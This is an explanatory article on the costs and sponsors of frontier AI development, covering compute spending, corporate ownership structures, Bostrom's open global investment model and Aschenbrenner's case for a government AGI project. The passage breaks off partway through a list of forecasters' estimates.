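# Who Funds and Builds Frontier AI: Companies, Governments, Individuals and Volunteers

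## What a frontier AI project needs and who pays for it today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 these are large models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude, which write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Because more capable systems keep replacing them, a project has to keep spending to stay at the frontier.

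A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust step by step while the model processes text, images and other data. This work runs on specialised chips in large data centres, and people in the field call the chips' processing power "compute". According to the statistics publisher Our World in Data, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate so far, at about 940 septillion calculations (9.4 × 10^26).

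At that scale, who should build frontier AI depends heavily on who can pay for it. Investor-owned companies do most of the building now. Some people would give the job to governments, alone or together. Others look to rich individuals, charities and groups with a shared mission, or to volunteers who pool their labour and computers. Whether any of them could do it depends first on what a project has to pay for.

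### Sponsor, builder and final say

A sponsor supplies the money or the computers for an AI project, whether or not it directs the work. A builder is the organisation or group that designs and trains the system. The person or body with the final say over what the builder trains and releases may be neither the sponsor nor the people who do the training.

Anthropic's share structure shows that investors in a frontier AI company can have little control over it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, describes one class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, that has economic rights and almost no votes. The founders' company holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no economic rights. A trust, also without an economic stake, can elect a majority of the board.

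A sponsor can also be a supplier. Microsoft, for example, invests in OpenAI and sells it computing power. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculates that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs on one income statement went to Microsoft. Such a sponsor gets part of its money back as sales, so the sum it invests overstates what it has put at risk.

### What each input is for

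R&D compute is the processing power a builder spends on finding out how to make a better model. Researchers come up with ideas and write the code to test them, and the compute runs the tests, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for how the two combine:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

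"Software progress" here means better methods, as distinct from more hardware. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both compute and labour doubles progress. Doubling compute alone raises it by about 37%, and doubling labour alone by about 46%. The exponents are a modelling choice and are not reliable to the second decimal. If the general shape is right, a sponsor with plenty of chips and few researchers gains little from another chip, and a large group of researchers without chips gains little from adding more people.

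The final training run is the single large computation that produces a released model. It comes after the experiments, and people who quote the cost of training a model usually mean the cost of this run.

Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Its cost rises with the number of users and the length of their tasks. A sponsor who wanted a frontier model only for study could avoid most of this cost, but would also give up the income from customers, who pay for inference.

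Staff do engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. AI systems now do some of this work, so the line between staff and compute has started to blur. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026 and that safety work took about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

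Models learn from data, and its cost is easy to overlook because it rarely gets its own line in a company's accounts. Collecting and cleaning data takes staff time, and generating synthetic data (training examples written by other models) takes R&D compute. Companies sometimes also face legal costs years later. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic made a first payment of $450 million in August 2026 under its settlement with authors over pirated books.

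### The bill, line by line

AI companies rarely publish their costs in this detail. The research group Epoch AI assembled figures for three companies in 2025: Anthropic and the much smaller Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai. The amounts are in millions of dollars, with each item's share of total expenses in brackets.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
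| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference compute | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including all other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | (within staff) | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

The two kinds of compute together made up 70% of expenses at Anthropic, 57% at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai. R&D compute was the largest single expense at all three companies.

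The Chinese columns come from stock-market filings and are more reliable than the Anthropic column, which Epoch AI estimated from press reports. Epoch AI counted the reported $4.1 billion for training as R&D compute. It then estimated inference at 60% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue, because a reported gross margin of 40% means the other 60% went to serving customers. A later Anthropic filing allows a partial check. The investment-research firm Sacra, in *Anthropic*, cites the filing for a compute and infrastructure expense of $4.381 billion in the first nine months of 2025. To reach Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion, Anthropic would have had to spend about $2.4 billion in the last quarter, compared with roughly $2.0 billion in the quarter before, which looks about right for a company growing this fast.

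Anthropic's bill then grew enormously. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, against revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue plus the loss gives total operating expenses of about $17.0 billion, so compute made up 53% of them. Everything else, staff included, came to about $8.0 billion. (The much-quoted net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor guide to what the project cost. Most of it came from revaluing financial instruments such as convertible notes as the company's own value rose.)

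Anthropic spent another $9.863 billion on compute in the third quarter, according to Sacra. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, puts that at 58% of the quarter's revenue. About half of the compute spending went on capacity rented at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's statement that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Sponsors who can commit years ahead therefore tend to pay less for compute, the largest input.

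*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that most of the first-half compute went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. On that estimate, serving customers cost less than $3 billion of the $8.945 billion total. Customers paid more than five times that, and the surplus helped pay for research.

Customers have become the main payers at Anthropic. Its revenue covered about 46% of its expenses in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and about 96% of its operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. In 2025, revenue covered 17% of expenses at MiniMax and 9% at Z.ai, and investors made up the difference. Epoch AI (2026) calculated that the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. But builders order capacity years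 before they use it, so current revenue does not show who will pay for it. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and will have to issue shares and borrow to cover whatever its customers do not.

### Why the final training run is a small part of the cost

A frontier AI project has to pay for much more than its final training run, so far fewer sponsors can afford one than could afford the run alone. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

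For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took R&D compute spending from stock-market filings and matched it to models that came out about one quarter later, since the spending precedes the release. They then estimated how many calculations each model's training took and turned that into money:

cost = calculations ÷ (chip's peak calculations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

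They assumed Nvidia H800 chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 calculations per second, rented at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and running at 15% to 35% of that peak during the main phase of training. At 25% of peak, a run of 10^25 calculations would take about 11 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million at $2 an hour. By the same method, training GPT-6 Astra would cost roughly $2 billion, although newer chips would lower that figure.

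The OpenAI figure, for 2024, is less certain. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents shown to investors, which gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. About $500 million of that, or 10%, went to final runs. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share about 8%. The cost of the largest run, for GPT-4.5, is also uncertain, because estimates range from 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Even with these uncertainties, final runs cost far less than half of the total.

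The rest of the money pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of which ideas work before the company commits to a big run, and models that are never released. Some of it pays for chips that sit idle when experiments fail, wait in queues or need debugging. Denain and Wu therefore point out that their shares measure spending. Final runs keep the chips busier, so they probably account for a larger share of the calculations performed than of the money spent.

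On these figures, a sponsor would need to budget four to ten times the cost of the final training runs for total R&D compute. Salaries and the cost of serving users are extra.

A latecomer might need to spend less because it can read what the leaders publish, train on the output of their models, or skip the work of finding out whether something is possible. If so, followers should use a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs. MiniMax has the highest share of the three companies, which fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's drops to about 12% without one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost is very uncertain. Three companies are too few to show how much a follower saves, and a company that saves money this way would still be behind the frontier.

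### Today's builders and their sponsors

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading builders used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The table also lists each builder's main type of sponsor and includes the two Chinese companies from the cost figures.

| Builder | Main type of sponsor | Source of compute | H100 equivalents, December 2025 |
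|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private investors, including Microsoft | Rents from cloud companies | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company's cash (Google) | Parent's data centres | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | Listed company since November 2026; private investors before | Rents from cloud companies | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Parent company's cash (Meta) | Parent's data centres | 1.00 million |
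| SpaceXAI | Founder (Elon Musk); now part of SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026 | Parent's data centres | 0.62 million |
| MiniMax | Listed company since January 2026 | Rents | No estimate |
| Z.ai | Listed company since January 2026 | Mostly rents | No estimate |

The ranking at the top is uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind is about 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. The gap between the American and Chinese builders is much more certain. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent around $200 million or less on R&D compute over a year, while OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

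Renting computing power can make AI developers depend on their competitors. SpaceX trains models that compete with Claude, yet Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to use its supercomputers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

No state is the main sponsor of any builder in the table, though some states own shares. According to Sacra, Anthropic has had several kinds of sponsor in five years. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million and included other wealthy individuals. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, and MGX of Abu Dhabi joined it. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May, more than five hundred times the 2021 sum. Individuals could fund a new frontier company in 2021, but rounds as large as those in 2026 come from institutions.

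Universities have nearly dropped out of this work. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023. "Notable" is a broad category that includes models that set a new state of the art or came into wide use. Industry's share is even higher among the largest models. The seven largest training runs in Our World in Data's December 2026 chart all belong to OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Meta or Google. The chart is incomplete because about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute estimate, but the missing leaders are also mostly company models. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the shift to the data, compute and talent that such models now require, and advise universities against trying to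 compete at the frontier.

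## The case for companies owned by many investors

Supporters of corporate sponsorship point out that companies already build frontier AI and have the chips, staff and customers. Any new sponsor would have to assemble these, or take them from the companies, before it could train a competitive model.

Companies can also raise money quickly from investors. Anthropic could raise billions of dollars without waiting for a legislature to vote. Each investor can decide whether to back a company without anyone else's permission.

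*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, describes markets as a process of discovery, in which firms try different designs and customers decide which survive. It argues that officials who owned the firms would have to choose between designs themselves, and that companies would then work on pleasing officials. Its example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the routes and prices of American airlines. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to fix the board in the 1970s, decided that it served the airlines so thoroughly that the only remedy was to abolish it.

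In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) add that a government with shares in some AI companies would profit from decisions it makes as their regulator. They note that when the US Treasury became the controlling shareholder of General Motors after the 2008 crisis, politicians lobbied over which dealerships and plants would close. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that the danger is greater in a young industry, because officials are more likely to back the wrong firm.

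Competing firms can also check one another. If one company's model gives slanted answers, users can switch to a competitor's. They could not do that if the state controlled all the leading models. R Street worries most about this loss of choice because people increasingly get their information from AI.

These arguments work best for faults that customers can see. A programmer will drop a model that writes bad code, but has less reason to drop a company that takes risks with other people's safety. R Street accepts generally applicable regulation for such problems. Customers also have less influence over a company that depends on investors' money, as MiniMax and Z.ai did in 2025. Investors, in turn, may be too strict. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that both companies could collapse if investors stop expecting growing returns, no matter how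 many people use their products.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the case for companies into a plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. He describes the plan as close to the status quo and says he does not have very high conviction in it. He wanted to give people a detailed corporate option to compare with proposals for government projects.

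In Bostrom's example, a company called "AGI Corp" lists its shares on a stock exchange, where people all over the world can buy them. Foreign governments, including rivals of the host country, can also buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% per country. Pension funds, charities and state investment funds can hold shares for people who cannot afford their own.

The shares come in classes that carry equal profits but different votes. Bostrom's illustration gives class A one vote per share, class B ten and class C a thousand. Anyone could buy class A. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, which would give countries a reason to join, and founders and other key parties might receive class C. The effect on control can be very large. Suppose that 90% of the shares are class A, 9% class B and 1% class C:

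| Class | Votes per share | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 10 | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 1,000 | 1% | 84.7% |

Investors also need to believe that the host government will not expropriate the company, that is, seize it or take most of its value. Bostrom suggests several protections that a company could combine:

- Political leaders promise not to nationalise the company or single it out for punitive taxes, ideally in laws and treaties.
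- The company keeps some data centres and copies of its models abroad, where the host cannot easily seize them.
- Foreign governments hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres run only while enough of them keep sending signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the centres needed four messages, any six countries could shut them down by staying silent.
- Influential people at home and abroad own shares, and so have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

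Bostrom prefers to build on property law because he thinks it binds the United States more firmly than its international agreements do. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to cooperate on atomic energy during and after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Congress can also override a treaty with a later statute. For property the government takes, however, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires compensation, and foreign shareholders can sue for that compensation.

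The last part is a safety framework set by the host government, which could block a release, halt the development of more advanced models or require staff vetting. Bostrom doesn't specify the rules. He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with fast progress, so he suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials working inside the company, or a formal partnership.

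*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different way to deal with the speed problem. The government would license several private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models, and the certifiers would compete to find better methods of oversight. Because the scheme is voluntary, it would have the least effect on companies willing to forgo the legal protection.

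### One company or several

Bostrom's plan has a one-company version and a many-company version. In the one-company version, governments help AGI Corp take a large lead. They might give it subsidies and tax breaks, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips, and waive competition law so that it can buy those competitors. The many-company version leaves out this help. The present situation is close to this version, and became closer in 2026 when SpaceX and Anthropic listed their shares.

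Bostrom takes no side in this choice, which depends on what one fears most. If AGI resembles earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If AGI could escape human control, the leading developer may need to pause for some months to test safeguards, which would be hard with competitors close behind.

The free-market case is much weaker for the one-company version, though, because users could no longer turn to a competitor and the government would have picked the winner, which R Street and the Cato writers want to prevent. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless rates the concentration of power as "low" with one company and "high" in a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Many of its ratings are the writers' own judgement, and the "low" rating is hard to accept for a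 company that has absorbed its competitors with state help, particularly if a few people hold the class C shares.

### The inequality calculation

Bostrom argues that a government project is fairer than a company only within its own country, where every citizen has a stake in it. He compares the two worldwide using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 when one person holds everything.

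To calculate it, line people up from the smallest holding to the largest and plot what share of the total the poorest 10%, 20% and so on hold together. If B is the area under that curve, with both axes running from 0 to 1, the coefficient is

G = 1 − 2B

The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population. If every American owned an equal share of a national project and everyone else owned nothing, the curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of humanity and then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it would be a triangle with base 0.042 and height 1, so B = 0.021 and G = 0.958, or about 0.96.

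Bostrom estimates the inequality of the company's ownership by starting from the Gini coefficient of global wealth, about 0.89. Shares are more concentrated than wealth in general, so he puts the coefficient for global stock ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. This is a rough estimate because standard databases do not measure it precisely. On these figures, the company's ownership would be slightly more equal than the national project's.

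The gap is small and specific to a project owned by one country. When a fraction *p* of humanity owns a project equally, the coefficient is simply 1 − *p*, so a group of countries with 8% to 10% of the world's people would match Bostrom's estimate for shares. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany, which together have roughly 9%. (Forethought would not divide ownership equally among their residents.)

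The ranking reverses if inequality is measured by how much the top 1% of humanity would own. In the national project, they would own at most 24% of the total (1 ÷ 4.2). The richest 1% already own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger part of its shares. The company does better on the Gini coefficient because many moderately wealthy people outside the United States own something, even though the very rich own much more.

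The calculation also treats votes as if they followed profits. If a handful of people hold a fraction *s* of the votes and the rest are spread like global stock ownership, with a coefficient *g*, the coefficient for votes is about

1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *g*)

If *g* is 0.91 and class C holds 84.7% of the votes, as in the example above, the result is 0.99, which is more unequal than the national project. The two are equally unequal when insiders hold a little over half the votes, and the founders' company at Anthropic, with 50.1% on general matters, is close to that point. But Bostrom points out that equal control over a national project is also an idealisation. Harry Truman learned of the Manhattan Project only after Roosevelt's death, even though he had been vice president.

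People without savings would own nothing directly in AGI Corp. Poor Americans would therefore do worse than in an equally owned national project, while poor people elsewhere would get no direct share from either. Bostrom calls this unfortunate and hopes that governments and charities will buy shares for them. Those who buy shares late pay a price that already reflects much of the company's expected success. The writer Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. By August 2025 the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion and the public still could not buy its shares, so much of the gain had gone to a group far smaller than the world's shareholders.

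Bostrom expects taxes to widen the company's advantage, because governments in many countries would tax shareholders' gains and spend the money on services. He concedes, however, that tax on the company itself would go mainly to the host country. A national project could also spend its profits on public services or foreign aid, so it is unclear whether taxes favour the company or the national project. The argument still supports a narrower claim, that a national project is not automatically more inclusive, because it excludes nearly everyone outside the country that owns it.

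### Legitimacy

AGI could change the lives of people who own no shares and never agreed to the risk. Shareholders' votes depend on their wealth, which is an odd basis for making decisions on everyone's behalf. Shareholder control might also be hard to undo, since a company that owned the first AGI would have enormous means to protect its owners.

Bostrom replies that the model should be compared with realistic alternatives, and that people outside the United States would have even less say in an American government project. Citizens could still vote, protest and lobby for regulation. He also describes a double veto, in which the company and the host government would each have to approve a risky step, while a state project would need only the government's approval. He intends the model for the period before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), after which people may need to rethink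 governance altogether.

The double veto is an advantage if the company and the government disagree, but it does little when both want to move fast. Bostrom's other reply is much weaker against a project shared by many states. He grants that people might see a collaboration between governments as more legitimate than a corporation, and argues instead that one would be hard to set up. Forethought tentatively prefers the shared project to regulated private companies, mainly because a monopoly could reduce racing, though it worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power.

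Some readers objected to building AGI at all, arguing that nobody has asked the public what risk of extinction it would accept. Bostrom answered that his paper does not address whether anyone should build AGI, and that someone who wants to stop AGI would not choose his model.

### Profit and haste

A company earns more if it releases a product before its competitors, so it can have a financial incentive to cut safety work short. Bostrom acknowledges this problem in the many-company version, where a firm that holds back a harmful product may lose the business to another. Critics of the paper also pointed to tobacco and fossil fuels, where people acted against the public interest for profit.

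Bostrom answers the charge that companies are unusually corrupt by noting that officials, university heads and charity executives abuse their positions too, and that governments can forbid profitable activities that do harm. But even honest managers would feel pressure to release systems early. The remedies are to impose strict rules on all competitors or to allow only one company, and neither would stop another country from racing. Bostrom hopes that rival governments with shares in AGI Corp would feel less urgency, but says this is certainly not enough at present to make them abandon their own projects.

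Wei Dai objected that the model also rewards founders and early investors who, in his view, made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom would not confiscate the gains of people who followed the existing rules. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, as long as total rates stayed well below 100%.

*The Equation of Human Unpredictability* criticises Bostrom's model for assuming that people will cooperate despite greed and struggles for power. The criticism is only partly fair, because Bostrom relies on greed to make powerful shareholders defend the company. The common framework for responsible AI would need more goodwill than his model does.

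### Seizure and restriction by the host government

The value of a promise to investors depends on the government that makes it. Critics noted that China limits foreign investment and exerts strong control over companies. Bostrom replied that this makes the model less likely to be adopted there but no less desirable. He cited the strong demand for US government bonds as a sign that investors still trust the United States to keep its commitments.

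Events in 2026 have tested that trust. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would take half the shares of the largest AI companies as a one-time tax (Fortune, 2026). The shares would go into a $7 trillion public fund, and newer companies would owe the tax once their annual AI sales reached $200 million (Avi-Yonah, 2026, *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*). Bostrom wants governments to renounce special taxes of this kind. US courts do not usually treat taxes as takings, so the Fifth Amendment might not protect shareholders, but a tax this large, paid in shares, would raise new legal questions.

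A government can also control a company without owning much of it. R Street reports that the Trump administration acquired stakes or "golden shares", which carry special veto rights, in a dozen companies within a year, and used its rights over U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a confrontation between the US Department of War and Anthropic in early 2026 over military use of its AI. Huddleston and DeHaven recount that in June the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company suspended access to both for all users. Anthropic's shareholders kept their shares, but the company could not sell the two models for a time.

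This problem is part of the model itself, because Bostrom wants the host government to be able to stop an unsafe system, and a government could also use that power for political reasons. Keys held by other countries would limit the power, but a government that saw AI as vital to its security would be unlikely to let those countries switch off its data centres. Investors also can't count on company leaders to resist state ownership. Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately proposing a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his bill.

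## The case for a government project, national or shared

Some people think governments should direct the building of frontier AI themselves instead of buying shares in the companies that build it. In a national project, one state would direct the work, through its own staff or contractors. In a shared project, several states would own or direct it together.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for a US project

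The best-known case for a national project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024. In June of that year he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the future of AI. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running a project to build AGI and then superintelligence. According to a Fortune profile (Goldman, 2025), he has since built a $1.5 billion hedge fund on the essay's ideas, so he has a financial stake in some of its forecasts.

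Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He thinks officials will take charge once they see what AI can do, whether or not people in San Francisco like it. He also thinks they should. His reasons are military power, secrecy, and the resources and authority of a state.

He expects superintelligence to hack an enemy's critical systems, design drones that could destroy a nuclear deterrent in a surprise attack, and help people make new biological weapons. He thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that the whole US arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. A government that believed this would be very unlikely to leave the technology to a start-up.

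The argument from secrecy starts from the fact that a trained model is a file, so a spy who copies it gets the finished product without paying for the research or training. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably cannot prevent this if Chinese intelligence makes the theft its top priority. Preventing it would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work in sealed rooms and physical protection for the data centres. He thinks the need for security alone is, in some sense, enough to make a government project necessary.

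In *Four institutions for governing and developing frontier AI*, Belfield (2024) assesses AI companies' security on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. A developer needs level four or five to resist a determined state. In September 2024 no AI company had reached even level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield explains that companies won't fix this alone because strict security slows research and drives recruits away, and because a US employer isn't allowed to reject foreign citizens unless the government requires it.

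Aschenbrenner's last premise is that only a state can command enough chips, electricity and authority. He expected a trillion-dollar computing cluster, and thought Congress would have to get involved because the investment would run to trillions. He also does not want a chief executive to hold power comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He does not trust company boards to prevent this, because OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days. A state in charge of all the leading developers could also make them slow down together to work on safety. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow when the situation was changing every week.

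These premises support different amounts of state involvement. Secrecy requires vetting rules and guards, and a proper chain of command requires officials who can overrule a chief executive. A government could arrange both without owning anything. Aschenbrenner largely accepts this and imagines a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI developers, much like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the companies would later sell civilian products, as Boeing sold the 707 after building bombers. The argument from money has weakened most since 2024, because investors have been willing to pay much more than most people expected. Anthropic's spending commitments already approach a trillion dollars.

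Aschenbrenner also admits that a government project might be incompetent. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped alert President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, but the first government committee took months to give Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research. Aschenbrenner expects the government to start similarly late and clumsily on AI, so he thinks officials should begin early.

### Which predictions have come true

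Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology have been much more accurate than his forecasts about politics. Two reviews grade them in detail: *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog post with evidence up to May 2026, and *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), written with a lot of help from AI.

| Forecast in June 2024 | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models will spend much longer thinking before they answer | OpenAI released such a model within months, and others followed |
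| The next generation or two will master a graduate-level science test on which the best model scored 60% | The top score passed 94% by May 2026 |
| Electricity will limit US data centres more than chips do | Makers of large gas turbines had sold out through 2027 |
| AI will earn $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI together reached an annual rate of $105 billion in August |
| Open-weight models will lag by a couple of years | They lagged by about three to six months |
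| Leading US developers will merge, Congress will appropriate trillions, and democracies will form a coalition | None of this had happened |
| A government AGI project will start by 2027 or 2028 | It had not started, but the deadline has not passed |

The verdict on his revenue forecast quickly went out of date. In March 2026, *How did Leopold do?* (2026) called the forecast his clearest miss, because the most generous estimate was then $60 billion. Five months later, two companies had together exceeded his figure.

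The political forecasts could still come true, but the government has mostly moved in another direction. In November 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy's laboratories to use AI for science. The order invoked the Manhattan Project but did not merge any companies. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the administration also loosened the chip export controls that Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia could sell China chips comparable to its H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

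The mistaken prediction about open-weight models matters most for the argument. If anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later, guarding the best one only delays rivals briefly. The two-year scorecard concludes that this weakens the case for a government project. One reader replied that open models were still too far behind to make the race less urgent. The reader has a point if Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could decide a war. If AI matters mainly because it makes whole economies more productive over several years, a lead of three to six months matters much less, and so does the secrecy that protects it.

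### States as customers

Aschenbrenner's premises also fit technologies that states never took over. Electricity spread fast, gave a huge advantage to the countries that had it, and became essential to every modern army. Yet no government built it in secret, and private firms still generate much of it. Armies also buy steel, explosives and computers from industries that sell mostly to other customers. Governments did start some technologies that private companies now run, such as the internet, which began as a US defence project.

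States can leave these industries open because they guard only the last few steps in making a weapon. A rival with plenty of electricity and jet engines still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that governments control nearly the whole chain, from material to finished bomb.

The disagreement is partly about whether AGI resembles a bomb or a supply of electricity. A bomb is a weapon as soon as it leaves the factory, but a general-purpose model might be closer to a raw input that an army has to combine with secret data, software and equipment. Armies already know how to protect those additions. Aschenbrenner's own essay gives this view some support, because it describes the models of 2024 as "hobbled" until someone builds tools around them. On one software test, GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems by itself and 14% to 23% inside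 a program called Devin.

A thief who had the model could probably supply the tools, though. A few engineers can build them in months, while training the model takes billions of dollars and a great many chips. The model is therefore the hard part to copy, as enriched uranium is for a bomb. This argument has become stronger since 2024 because frontier models now carry out long tasks with fairly ordinary tools.

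Even so, a government can protect an AI model without owning the company that built it. Private firms already design secret aircraft with vetted staff on guarded sites. In June 2026, the US government took two products off the market through export controls on Anthropic's models, without buying any shares in the company. Such events make outright ownership look less necessary than it did in 2024. A more serious worry about the customer model is that if officials wait until AI is plainly decisive, the code and chips may already have spread too widely for anyone to control.

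### From customer to owner

Governments can take at least five roles in a frontier AI project. The table orders them roughly by how much of the project the state takes on.

| Role of the state | What the state decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | What it buys, and on what terms | The US Department of Defense's $200 million contract with Anthropic |
| Regulator | What a company may build or sell | The export controls of June 2026 on two Anthropic models |
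| Part-owner | Some company decisions, through votes or vetoes | The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel |
| Director of contractors | What gets built and who receives it | The B-29 bomber, which Boeing made with the US military |
| Outright owner | Everything, including staffing | The Naval Research Laboratory, which the US Navy owns and runs |

The order is rough, because a regulator that can halt a training run has more power over it than a shareholder with 10% of the votes. The roles also overlap, since a government can be a company's customer, regulator and part-owner at once.

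Publicly owned AI development already exists below the frontier. Researchers in Switzerland trained the language model Apertus on Alps, a supercomputer at a public academic centre. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how much extra engineering this took, because the centre had built the machine for many kinds of science rather than for a single training job lasting months.

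A government can also act as a partner to AI companies, a role between customer and director. The economist Sebastien Laye, in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), wants the US government to copy its programme for COVID-19 vaccines. The government would set goals and tests, fund some risky research, coordinate computing power and protect companies against spies, while the companies built the models. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. The players stressed that the government needs people who understand frontier AI and a framework for working with the companies that build it.

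Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts how likely a government-led project was to be the first to build an AI that speeds up research on AI methods tenfold. The participants had to assume that someone in the United States would build such an AI by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

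The average answer was 34%, with an average uncertainty range of 11% to 61%. It splits into five routes:

- The government leads a consortium of several laboratories: 14%.
- It hires one private contractor: 9%.
- A government laboratory does the work: 4%.
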